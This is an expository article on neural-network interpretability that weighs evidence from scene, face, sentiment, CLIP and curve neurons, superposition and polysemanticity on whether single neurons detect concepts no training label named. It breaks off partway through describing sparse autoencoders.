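# Neurons as Concept Detectors: Do Networks Learn Concepts Outside Their Training Task?

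## What it means to say that a neuron detects a concept

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied an image network trained only to name the scene in a photograph, such as a bedroom or a street. They found neurons that fire on lamps, although none of the training photographs had a label for lamps.

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "bedroom", through a long series of simple sums. People choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the numbers used in those sums, and the finished network comes with no explanation of what they mean. The field of interpretability tries to explain them. One of its older methods is to pick a single neuron, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and look for what they have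 in common. When those inputs all show something recognisable, such as a lamp, researchers disagree about whether the network learned that concept without help, partly because "detects", "concept" and "without help" each have more than one meaning.

### Neurons, layers and labels

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed rule. The single number that comes out is its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

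(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666

The rule in this example keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a sum of about −3.02 for the same three inputs, so its activation is zero. A neuron "fires" on something when its activation is high.

Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In image networks, a neuron applies one set of weights at every position in the picture and produces a grid of numbers. Some researchers call the whole grid a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, but most of the work that Feucht and Bau discuss uses "neuron" for the whole grid. That sense is useful for detecting lamps, since a lamp can appear anywhere in a picture. To rank whole photographs, a researcher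 reduces the grid to one number, for instance by adding up its values.

The training task is what the network is trained to get right. The scene network had 2.4 million photographs, each labelled with one of 205 scene names, and training adjusted the weights to bring the network's answers closer to those labels. Lamps are an unlabelled concept for this network because "lamp", unlike "bedroom", was not one of the labels. Other networks train without human labels. For example, a text network can train on predicting the next character.

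None of this arithmetic involves lamps either. An activation of 0.666 has meaning, if any, only in comparison with the activations that other inputs produce.

### Concepts and detectors

A concept, in the thin sense that this debate needs, is a property that applies to some inputs and not to others. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, starts from that idea, and Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, puts it in terms of sets: a property simply is the set of all inputs that have it. The concept need not have a name. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, allow for concepts that a network reuses across many inputs and that people have no word for. (Philosophers ask a good deal more of anyone who is supposed to *have* a concept.)

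To call a neuron a concept detector is to claim that its activation indicates that a concept is present. How reliable the indication must be, and whether indication is enough, are open to dispute. For Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active on instances of the concept and removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's effect on the network's predictions. Barez and colleagues set similar conditions in their example of a neuron for "blue". It should activate strongly on the word and barely at all elsewhere, and manipulating it should shift the network's output towards or away from blue things. Much of the older evidence covers only activation, so it can show that a neuron indicates a concept but not that the network uses the neuron to make predictions.

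### The argument in steps

The reasoning that leads from the lamp pictures to the conclusion is short:

1. The neuron's activation is higher for some inputs than for others.
2. The difference matches a concept: the inputs with high activations contain lamps.
3. No label in the training data named lamps.
4. So the network learned the concept of a lamp by itself, and this neuron detects it.

Nobody denies that activations differ. What people contest there is how much the difference proves, which turns out to be very little.

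There are two separate objections to saying that a neuron matches a concept. The first is that the match can be inaccurate. Even if the few inputs that activate a neuron most strongly all show lamps, the neuron can also fire on many things that are not lamps and respond weakly to many lamps. The second is that a person supplied the concept "lamp" after looking at the pictures.

Anyone can check that "lamp" is missing from the training labels by reading the list, but people disagree about what its absence shows. If lamps help to tell a bedroom from a street, the scene labels may have taught the network about lamps indirectly, so it would be odd to say that the network learned the concept "by itself". If the neuron already responded to lamps when the weights were still random, it would also be wrong to say that the network "learned" to detect them.

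Even if the network did learn about lamps, this particular neuron may not be the detector. The concept might lie along a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons in a layer, to which this neuron contributes only weakly. Barez and colleagues report that the field has increasingly moved from single neurons to units of this kind. Or the neuron might track lamps reliably while the rest of the network does not use it, which would meet the first of Freiesleben's conditions but not the second.

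Freiesleben criticises a broader argument based on performance. The argument is that networks can now do tasks that only people could do before, and people use concepts to do them, so networks must have the same concepts stored somewhere in their parts. He finds strong evidence that networks perform well, mixed evidence that they learn human concepts and weak evidence that single neurons represent them. The lamp argument has an advantage over this one because it starts from something measured inside the network and does not have to assume that there is only one way to recognise a bedroom, but its conclusion still depends on every step.

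### Why a difference in activation proves little

Any threshold between a neuron's lowest and highest activation divides the inputs into two groups, whether the neuron's weights are trained or random. Every neuron also has five inputs that activate it most, so having them is not evidence that the neuron detects a concept.

The number of possible top fives is enormous. From 1,000 photographs one can choose five in

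(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120 = 8,250,291,250,200

ways, about 8.25 trillion. Suppose someone looks at one of these sets with 200 unrelated descriptions in mind, each true of half the photographs: taken indoors, contains a straight edge, mostly brown, and so on. A given description fits all five pictures in about one set out of 32. On average, then, around six of the 200 will fit five photographs drawn from a hat. A person who is allowed to invent descriptions while looking at the pictures has far more than 200 to choose from, so something will fit almost any top five.

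Taking Allen's definition literally makes this worse. If every set of inputs is a property, the five photographs share a property that nothing else has, which is membership in the set of those five. Within the 1,000 photographs, any two share exactly 2<sup>998</sup> properties, whether they show two lamps or a lamp and a shoe. Unless someone decides beforehand which properties count, "these inputs share a property" is true of any inputs.

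Five lamp pictures out of five would still be hard to put down to luck. If 50 of the 1,000 photographs contain a lamp, only about one set of five in 3.9 million consists entirely of lamp pictures. But five pictures are not enough to tell which description is right, because they probably also share lampshades, a bright patch above something dark, and the inside of a house. Allowing longer descriptions creates even more ways to fit the same pictures. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) matched neurons in an image network with formulas that combine several concepts, and the fit kept improving substantially up to a length of ten. When the researchers read the formulas for 128 neurons, they judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts.

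In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed two people sets of ten sentences and asked whether they saw a pattern. Each set contained either random sentences or the strongest inputs for one neuron in BERT, a language network, and the readers didn't know which. Both readers saw a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets (14%), and only one did in another 11 (38%), so at least one reader saw a pattern in about half of the random sets. For the neurons' strongest inputs, both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets (80%). That gap is large even for such a small sample, which means the readers were not just making the patterns up.

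But the patterns changed with the source of the text. Neuron 221 seemed to be about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from the question site Quora. With sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to be about historical events, or perhaps about sentences that open with a date. In novels, its strongest inputs described people pulling objects out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Across four collections of text, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Both readers also found a pattern 82% of the time for random weighted combinations of neurons, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is not specific to single neurons.

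The remedy is to choose the description first and then test it on inputs that played no part in choosing it. Each of the six accidental descriptions above has about a one in 32 chance of fitting another five photographs, so further testing quickly rules them out. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) uses a similar test to look for concepts outside a model's training vocabulary. The procedure assigns a word such as "rug" to a neuron, shows the network several images, and takes the one that activates the neuron most as the answer. With four images, guessing would be right a quarter of the time, which provides a baseline for comparison.

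Testing a neuron on new inputs from the same source is not always enough to establish what it detects. New questions from Quora would probably have seemed to confirm that neuron 221 detects songs, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets.

Accuracy also has to be compared with the score from always giving the same answer, which can be high. Allen trained a network to predict which chess piece a player will move next, then trained further models to read other facts about the board from the network's activations. The simplest of these models was right 95% of the time about whether White was in check, on boards it had not seen before. But White is in check on only 4.7% of the boards, so always answering "no" does just as well. Allen acknowledges that check is poorly predicted. He counts material advantage (whose pieces are worth more) as a success for the same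 model, at 77%, but one constant answer would be right on 76% of boards. His best model reached 81%.

### Three meanings of "independently of the training task"

People who say that a network learned a concept independently of its training task may mean that no label named the concept, that the task did not reward learning it, or that a neuron already responded to the concept before any training. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

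The lamp case shows a concept that had no label. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, calls a concept "emergent" if it is neither built into the network nor one of the labelled classes, but comes out of the learning process. His example is a network that learned about airplanes while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. "Airplane" was not one of the labels, but the task very likely rewarded learning the concept, because detecting airplanes would help the network recognise hangars.

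Showing that a task did *not* reward a concept requires data in which the concept is unrelated to the right answer. Photographs of real rooms are unsuitable because almost everything in a bedroom is evidence that it is a bedroom. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) instead made artificial images, each with a shape, a texture and a colour chosen so that none of the three predicted the others. They trained networks to name one of the three, then tested how well a simple decoder could read all three from the activations.

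They ran the same decoder on untrained networks, whose weights still had their random starting values. Colour was already perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer of one such network. In a second set of images, large letters built out of small letters, the decoder named the large letter and the small one more than 60% of the time, where guessing would have managed 4.3%. Training then strengthened whatever the task asked for and partly suppressed the rest, though the rest stayed above chance. (The decoder reads a whole layer at once, so these figures say what information the layer holds and not whether any single neuron responds to it.)

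The three meanings do not always coincide in these results. For a network that learns to name shapes, colour is neither labelled nor rewarded, and it was readable before training began. Shape is labelled and rewarded, but it was also partly readable before training. The lamps in the scene network are not labelled but probably are rewarded, and we would need to examine the same network before training to know whether any neuron already favoured them.

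A list of scene names that doesn't include "lamp" is not evidence that lamps were irrelevant to the task. A response that existed before training counts against the conclusion of the lamp argument, even though it seems as independent of the task as a response can be, because the network cannot have learned what its random weights already provided.

### Three views

Zhou and colleagues argue that networks learn unlabelled concepts and that single neurons come to detect many of them. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) describes the view that a concept is often spread across several neurons, and that one neuron often contributes to several concepts, because a network with fewer neurons than independent concepts cannot give each concept its own neuron. A third view is that the concept comes from the person interpreting the neuron. Räz gives the main reason for this view, which is that the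 same patch of an image fits many descriptions. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

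## The case that networks learn unlabelled concepts in single neurons

People who believe that single neurons learn to detect unlabelled concepts have argued mostly from examples. The five strongest examples were published between 2012 and 2025. They differ in how much the training data revealed about the concept and in how the researchers found the neuron, and both affect a good deal how well each example supports the claim.

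### Objects in a network that learned scenes

Zhou and colleagues found the lamp neurons by comparing two networks with the same layout, each trained from scratch. One was trained on the 2.4 million scene photographs and the other on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that labels each picture with an object from a list of 1,000. Only the ImageNet network had object labels, so it should have had more object detectors if such detectors come from labels.

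They ran about 200,000 photographs through both networks and kept the ones that activated each neuron most. A photograph of a bedroom contains many objects, so they then had to find which part the neuron was responding to. They covered one spot with a small square of random pixels, 11 pixels on a side, and measured how much the activation changed. They repeated this across the photograph, moving the square three pixels at a time, which produced about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph. If the activation changes a lot when the square covers the lamp and hardly at all when it covers the bed, the neuron is responding to the lamp.

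The same measurements showed that the 256 neurons in the last layer that still keeps track of position respond to an area about 72 pixels across on average, although the network's layout would have allowed 195.

Next, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, looked at the 60 image regions that activated a neuron most strongly. They named what the regions had in common in their own words, marked any regions that didn't fit, and put the name in one of six groups, ranging from simple lines and colours to objects and whole scenes. The set also included three decoy images that activated the neuron very weakly, and workers could not submit an answer unless they marked these as misfits.

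Zhou and colleagues called the share of fitting regions the neuron's precision and counted only neurons above 75%, which means at least 46 regions out of 60. About 60% of the neurons in each layer passed. (This precision covers only the strongest 60 regions, so it is kinder to a neuron than a figure for everything above a threshold would be.)

In the early layers of both networks, the named neurons responded mostly to lines and colours. In the later layers, the scene network had more neurons for objects and scenes than the ImageNet network, which had more for parts of objects. In the scene network, 141 of the 256 neurons in the layer described above detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The same layer of the ImageNet network had 15 neurons for dogs and several more for dogs' legs, heads and bodies, which is less surprising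 because many ImageNet labels are animals.

The comparison between the two networks is the best part of this evidence. Crowd workers may well be too ready to see objects in a set of pictures, but they named the neurons of both networks in the same way, so this bias cannot easily explain why they found more object detectors in the network trained without object labels.

A plausible reason for the result is that rooms consist of objects, so detecting objects helps a network recognise rooms. Zhou and colleagues took images of scenes that the network had named correctly and removed one piece at a time, always the piece whose loss least reduced the score for the right answer, until the network got the scene wrong. The remaining pieces included the bed in 87% of bedrooms, paintings in 81% of art galleries, and a bookcase in 96% of bookstores. Objects that had their own neurons also tended to be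 the most useful for telling scenes apart.

### Training with no labels at all

The scene network was trained with scene labels, but Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) used no labels in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion weights to reproduce each frame from the network's activations, with a penalty that kept most activations small. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The idea came from neuroscience, where researchers have long argued over "grandmother neurons", brain cells that respond only to one category of thing or even one person. Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them.

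After training, they tested every neuron on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 were faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. They repeated the search for cat faces and human bodies, using other sets of pictures with the same share of positive examples. They also ran the search on the network before training.

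| Concept | Always answering "no" | Best neuron before training | Best neuron after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 74.8% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 76.7% |

Le and colleagues used labels only after training, so the labels helped them find the face neuron but did not create it. They used labelled pictures to pick the best neuron and the best threshold, then reported the accuracy on those same pictures. Anyone who searches through enough neurons will find one that beats constant guessing by luck. The same search in the untrained network gained between 1.2 and 2.2 percentage points over constant guessing, which gives an idea of how much of the improvement is due to luck. Training added another 8.8 to 14.7 points.

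Further checks supported the description "face". The researchers used optimisation to produce the input that would activate the neuron most, and the result looked like a face. In a small test with ten faces, the neuron also kept responding when they enlarged, shifted or turned the faces.

In another control, Le and colleagues deleted every training frame in which a standard program found a face, and trained the network again. The best neuron then scored 72.5%, a large drop that shows seeing faces mattered. But only a little over half of the face neuron's lead over constant guessing depended on faces in the training data, and the retrained network still did well above guessing after seeing almost no faces. A simple template, the best of 100,000 patches taken at random from the training images, scored slightly higher than the retrained neuron, at 74.0%. The faces and the other pictures came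 from different photograph collections, so they may have differed in other ways that a neuron could pick up.

Five years later, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported a much more accurate neuron. It was in a text network with a single layer of 4,096 neurons, trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte). The training used no labels for whether a review was favourable.

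They came across the neuron while testing what the network had learned. They used labelled examples to train simple classifiers to predict whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative from all 4,096 activations. The training included a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. One neuron stood out for how much it contributed to the classifiers' predictions.

The researchers then tested the neuron alone. They ran IMDB film reviews through the network, recorded the neuron's activation at the end of each review, and used a single threshold to separate positive reviews from negative ones. This classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 neurons scored 92.88%, so adding the other 4,095 neurons increased the number of correct classifications by only about six per thousand reviews. The single neuron also did slightly better than an established method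 that other researchers had trained on labelled reviews to classify sentiment, which scored 91.87%. The neuron's activations formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones.

Radford and colleagues then fixed the neuron's value while the network generated new reviews. At one extreme it generated praise, and at the other mostly complaints, though some contained cheerful sentences. The researchers suggested that this might be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

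This is probably the best single example for the view. The concept is abstract, the neuron is accurate on text from another website, and the rest of the layer adds almost nothing. The researchers said they did not know why the network had concentrated sentiment in one neuron. The task is probably part of the reason, since the tone of a review helps predict the next words. The network's design may also have contributed. It was a kind of LSTM, an older type of text network that updates its memory one neuron at a time, and Radford and colleagues thought this might lead it to store a concept in a single neuron. If they were right, the sentiment neuron is weaker evidence about networks built in other ways.

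The network also did best on text similar to its training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier using the whole layer reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a much simpler classifier based on short phrases. Yelp reviewers write about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which rarely come up in product reviews.

### One subject, however it appears

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons that are harder to dismiss as responding only to a certain look than the lamp and face neurons are. They are all in the image network of CLIP, an OpenAI system that also has a text network. CLIP was trained to match images from the internet with the text that went with them.

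The best-known example is the Spider-Man neuron. According to OpenAI, it responds to a picture of a spider, to a picture of the written word "spider", and to Spider-Man himself, in costume or in a drawing. The pixels in these images have almost nothing in common. By comparison, a person detector that Goh and colleagues showed from InceptionV1, an older image network, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text. The closest match they knew of to the Spider-Man neuron was a neuron in the human brain, which researchers described in 2005. It responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name.

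The team looked for such neurons by examining the photographs that activated each neuron most, using optimisation to produce images that activate it strongly, and turning English words into pictures to see which ones had the same effect. They checked 50 neurons from one late layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, responding to several things that each made sense, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The team also made these judgements themselves, without the blind comparison against random sets that Bolukbasi and colleagues used on BERT.

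They examined a neuron for Donald Trump more thoroughly, collecting about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorting them by hand. Among images that activated the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% had to do with Trump. Images of people close to him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated it less strongly. Other neurons also responded to related things. One for Barack Obama responded weakly to Michelle Obama, and one for yellow responded to the words "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues therefore compared these neurons to topics and were wary of the name "concept neurons", which they thought might lead people to overinterpret them.

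CLIP is a weaker example of learning without labels. Many captions for pictures of Spider-Man presumably contain his name, so they worked as untidy labels. The captions did not require a single neuron in the image network to respond to the photograph, the drawing and the written word alike, but Goh and colleagues saw even that as a natural result of matching images to language.

OpenAI also reported that CLIP has no dedicated neuron for the vast majority of people it recognises, and represents them with combinations of neurons instead. CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but OpenAI never found a San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information lay in a direction or something more complicated.

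Schwettmann (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied GPT-J, a language network, connected to an image network so that it could write captions. Schwettmann estimated how much each neuron in GPT-J contributed to a caption and worked out which words it made more likely. Across images, some neurons turned a particular kind of visual content into related words and had a consistent effect on the captions. Since GPT-J had been trained only on text, these neurons were probably reusing concepts they had learned from it.

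### Objects that nobody mentioned

When a network is trained on captions from all over the internet, nobody can be sure that a concept went unnamed. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* examines a network whose vocabulary was small enough to check. Vong and colleagues had trained it to match video frames with speech, using about 200 hours of video recorded from one child's point of view between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings supplied 600,285 frames and 37,500 utterances that adults had addressed to the child.

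The 2025 study labelled neurons using CLIP rather than crowd workers. Its list of 30,427 words came from the child's transcripts, the most common words in English and the names of the objects in the test. CLIP scored how well each word fitted each picture in a large set, and every neuron received the word whose scores best matched its pattern of activations. If several neurons got the same word, only the closest match went forward to the test with four pictures. The test pictures showed single objects from 200 classes on a white background.

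The chosen neuron picked the right picture 76.81% of the time for objects whose names were not in the network's vocabulary, such as helmets, staplers, binoculars and chessboards, and 79.50% of the time for objects whose names were. Chance is 25%. When the network was tested in the ordinary way, by matching pictures to words, it scored only 36.18% on objects in its vocabulary, so its single neurons could tell objects apart far better than that test indicated.

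Another network, trained on the same video but without any speech, did about as well, scoring 77.96% on objects outside the vocabulary and 77.53% on those inside it. Adult speech seems to have made little difference to which objects the neurons could detect, which is consistent with the idea that networks learn concepts without labels.

The comparison with random weights is less favourable. The study replaced the image network's trained weights with random ones and repeated the naming. The procedure found neurons for slightly less than half of the object classes in the trained network and for around 28% in the random one. So more than half of the trained network's score on this measure could come from the naming procedure and the network's layout. The study acknowledges that some of the names are spurious, which is why it added the test with four pictures.

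That test has its own weaknesses. The test pictures came from a collection also used in choosing the words, so the neurons would probably score below 76.81% on new pictures. The test also covers only the classes for which the procedure found a neuron. Some of the "unnamed" objects are doubtful too, because the study counts "ceiling fan" and "golf ball" as outside the vocabulary, although "fan" and "ball" are in it. That objection doesn't apply to helmets and staplers. The result still supports the view, but less strongly than it appears from the headline figures.

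### From examples to a general claim

By 2020 some researchers thought they had enough examples to propose a theory. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that people can understand and study, and that weights join these features into small working parts called circuits. They also claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks, which they called universality. They described all of these claims as speculative. They defined a feature as a direction, which is often, but not always, a single neuron, so their theory does not need every concept to have its own neuron.

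Their best evidence was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different angle. They checked these in seven ways:

1. They used optimisation to produce images that activate the neurons, and got curves.
2. They looked at photographs with strong and middling activations. The strong ones showed curves at the expected angle, and the middling ones showed less perfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle.
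3. They drew artificial curves, straight lines and corners. Only curves near the right angle activated a neuron strongly.
4. They rotated a picture and watched one neuron's activation fall as that of the next neuron in the family rose.
5. They read the weights coming in from earlier neurons and found the positive ones arranged along a curve.
6. They followed the weights going out and found neurons for circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
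7. They set the weights of a new detector by hand, from their own description, and it behaved much like the original.

This is much stronger evidence than a theme found in five pictures. The handmade detector is especially hard to dismiss, because a description that someone had merely read into the pictures would be unlikely to let anyone rebuild the neuron by hand. But curves are simple, and the dispute is mainly about things like lamps, faces and cars. Olah and colleagues also described a more complex neuron, which detects dog heads by combining separate pathways for those facing left and right, but they said that several of the seven checks take a lot of work for such neurons.

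They also found a concept they had not expected. Some neurons respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. The researchers could not make sense of them at first, but these neurons probably help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Since nobody was looking for this concept, it is harder to argue that people projected it onto the network. The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues agreed that such neurons were a serious problem for their programme.

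They had less evidence for universality, and called it "anecdotal". They found curve detectors, and the neurons that detect fine detail next to smooth areas, in four networks with different architectures. They also saw a couple of simple features like these both in networks trained on scenes and in networks trained on objects. But they warned that the activations of two neurons in different networks can rise and fall together even if the neurons detect different things, as might happen with a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies.

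Other comparisons suggest that simple features recur more reliably than complex ones. Zhou and colleagues looked at the 100 images that most activated each layer of their two networks. In an early layer, ImageNet supplied 55% of these images for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In a late layer, the figures were 78% and 24%. The 2025 study of the infant network compared it layer by layer with CLIP and with a network trained on ImageNet, using a measure of how similarly two layers represent the same images. The early layers were similar. The last layer of the infant network had very little in common with any layer of the other two. It also had fewer neurons for objects and scenes than the ImageNet network, which the study attributes to the narrow range of things the child's camera recorded.

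Even networks trained on the same task do not always learn the same detectors. Goh and colleagues found neurons that responded to a subject in photographs, drawings and words in every size of CLIP they examined, but it was partly chance which people a model had a dedicated neuron for. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found such a neuron in every model.

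## The case that concepts are spread over many neurons

Researchers who think that concepts are spread over many neurons regard cases like CLIP's missing San Francisco neuron as normal. They agree that networks learn concepts that aren't labeled in their training data, but they think it is a mistake to look for those concepts in single neurons. In their view, a network stores a concept as a direction in the space of neuron activations, and one neuron contributes to many directions.

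The evidence starts with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The usual example for images is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For language, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language network that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a website) and Korean text. You can't tell from this neuron's activation alone which of the four is present.

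A neuron's strongest inputs can hide the fact that it responds to many unrelated things. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia, a family of language networks that read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One neuron in the smallest Pythia network fires on the second word of "prime factors", on part of "International Coven" and on many other unrelated strings. But in a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest inputs came from German words starting with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 would have wrongly labelled the neuron a detector of those German words.

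### More concepts than neurons

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small artificial networks do this, and worked out when it helps.

You can plot the activations of a two-neuron layer as a point on a graph, with one neuron on each axis. Each concept has a direction, and the point moves in that direction when the concept is present. If two directions are at right angles, moving along one doesn't change the point's position along the other. A layer has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has neurons, but the number that fit *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Directions that are only almost at right angles interfere, so the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of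 others.

The smallest interesting case is three concepts in two neurons. If the concepts are equally important and equally rare, Elhage and colleagues say that the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. With the first arrow along the first neuron's axis, the activations are:

| Concept present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
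| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

(These two neurons pass on their sums unchanged, so their activations can be negative.)

To read out a concept, the network multiplies each activation by the number in that concept's row, adds up the results and turns a negative total into zero. If only B is present, the total for B is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The totals for A and C are both −0.5, which become zero, so the network recovers B exactly. It also recovers A exactly when only A is present, and C when only C is present.

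The readouts become inaccurate when concepts occur together. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the readouts are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. Setting the negative readout to zero leaves the right two concepts at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and the network recovers nothing.

This is why superposition is worthwhile when concepts are rare. Suppose each concept is either present or absent, independently of the others, and is present in a share *p* of inputs. The triangle's average squared error, summed over the three concepts, is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. Giving A and B a neuron each and always guessing *p* for C has an error of *p*(1 − *p*). The triangle has the smaller error whenever *p* is below one third. Its error is about 65 times smaller when each concept appears in 1% of inputs, but more than twice as large when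 each appears in half of them.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks to store five concepts of differing importance in two numbers. When the concepts were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks that didn't turn negative readouts into zero never stored more concepts than they had room for at right angles.

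The triangle also shows that a search through single neurons can miss a concept. A seems to have its own neuron, and B makes the second neuron fire. C makes both activations negative, so looking at the strongest inputs for each neuron would not reveal it, although the layer stores C exactly as well as A.

Nothing in this example favours single neurons, because turning all three arrows by the same angle changes every activation but not the readouts. However, most neurons pass their sums through a fixed rule, one neuron at a time. Elhage and colleagues think this encourages concepts to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

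They also warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Gurnee and colleagues then found what they believed was the first case in a real language network. Pythia processes "social security" as two tokens, although the pair means something quite different from its parts. Three neurons in an early layer respond to the pair but mostly not to either word without the other. Each neuron is a poor detector by itself because it also fires on many unrelated strings, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed, because the other strings that activate each neuron mostly differ. The researchers looked at 21 such compound words, all of which suit superposition well because only one pair of words can end at any given token, which is the condition under which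 the triangle makes no mistakes.

### Several meanings without superposition

If a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one concept. But this can also happen when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. For example, two neurons can store two concepts as arrows at 45 degrees to the axes, so that concept A gives activations of 0.71 and 0.71 and concept B gives 0.71 and −0.71. The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds equally to both concepts, but the network still recovers both exactly, even when they occur together, because the arrows are at right angles. A neuron can also look polysemantic when it tracks a single concept that the person studying it doesn't recognise.

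Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, tried to study polysemantic neurons without superposition. They used image networks that link each class to at most five neurons in the last layer, all with equal weight, so the score for a class is the sum of its neurons' activations. They argue that this design rules out superposition in that layer. One of their networks classified 200 bird species and 196 car models using only 50 such neurons, or about 40 classes per neuron. Many neurons were used for both birds and cars, which have little in common except colour.

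To count a neuron's meanings, they took training pictures from the classes it served and recorded how active the neurons in earlier layers were. They compressed each record to a single number and counted the clusters these numbers formed. Neurons averaged 2.64 clusters, and the clusters separated birds from cars with 100% accuracy. The procedure used the names of the bird species and car models, but no information that they came from two different collections. In a network for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average was 4.93. Neurons that served more classes generally had more meanings, which makes sense if training rewards a neuron for firing on any of its classes and no single property covers them all.

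The clusters also improved the network's predictions. Norrenbrock and colleagues had the network list enough candidate labels to include the right one 88% of the time. On ImageNet, separating each neuron's meanings cut the average list to 66% of its former length. Before the separation, a neuron that fired on a gull would also raise the score of every car label it helped predict.

I would trust the split between birds and cars more than the averages.

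A variant of the procedure that improved the predictions slightly more found 4.33 meanings per neuron instead of 2.64 in the same mixed collection. Before the last stage of training, the researchers had also fixed which classes each neuron served. Their result therefore shows that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, but not how often they do in ordinary networks.

For language networks, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's behaviour into several descriptions instead of using one. A language model reads the texts that activate the neuron most and lists every plausible cue for its activation. It then breaks the list into single conditions, and a clustering step groups those with similar meanings. Finally, the model rewrites each group's description over about five rounds, using a score for how well the description predicts the neuron's activations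 on other text.

The neurons averaged 2.2 to 2.5 meanings in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. These counts are probably less reliable than the ones for birds and cars, because a model told to keep every plausible cue will find several themes in almost any set of texts, much as the readers in the BERT study sometimes saw patterns in random sentences. The rewriting raised the scores in every layer tested, but only to between 0.39 and 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match.

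### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing the concepts beforehand. Since 2023 the most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active items from a much larger set of directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used it on Pythia as follows:

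1. They ran text through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. In the smallest network, this gave 512 numbers per token.
2. The autoencoder turned the 512 numbers into a longer list, for instance of 1,024 entries, using weighted sums and setting negative results to zero. Each entry belongs to one direction.
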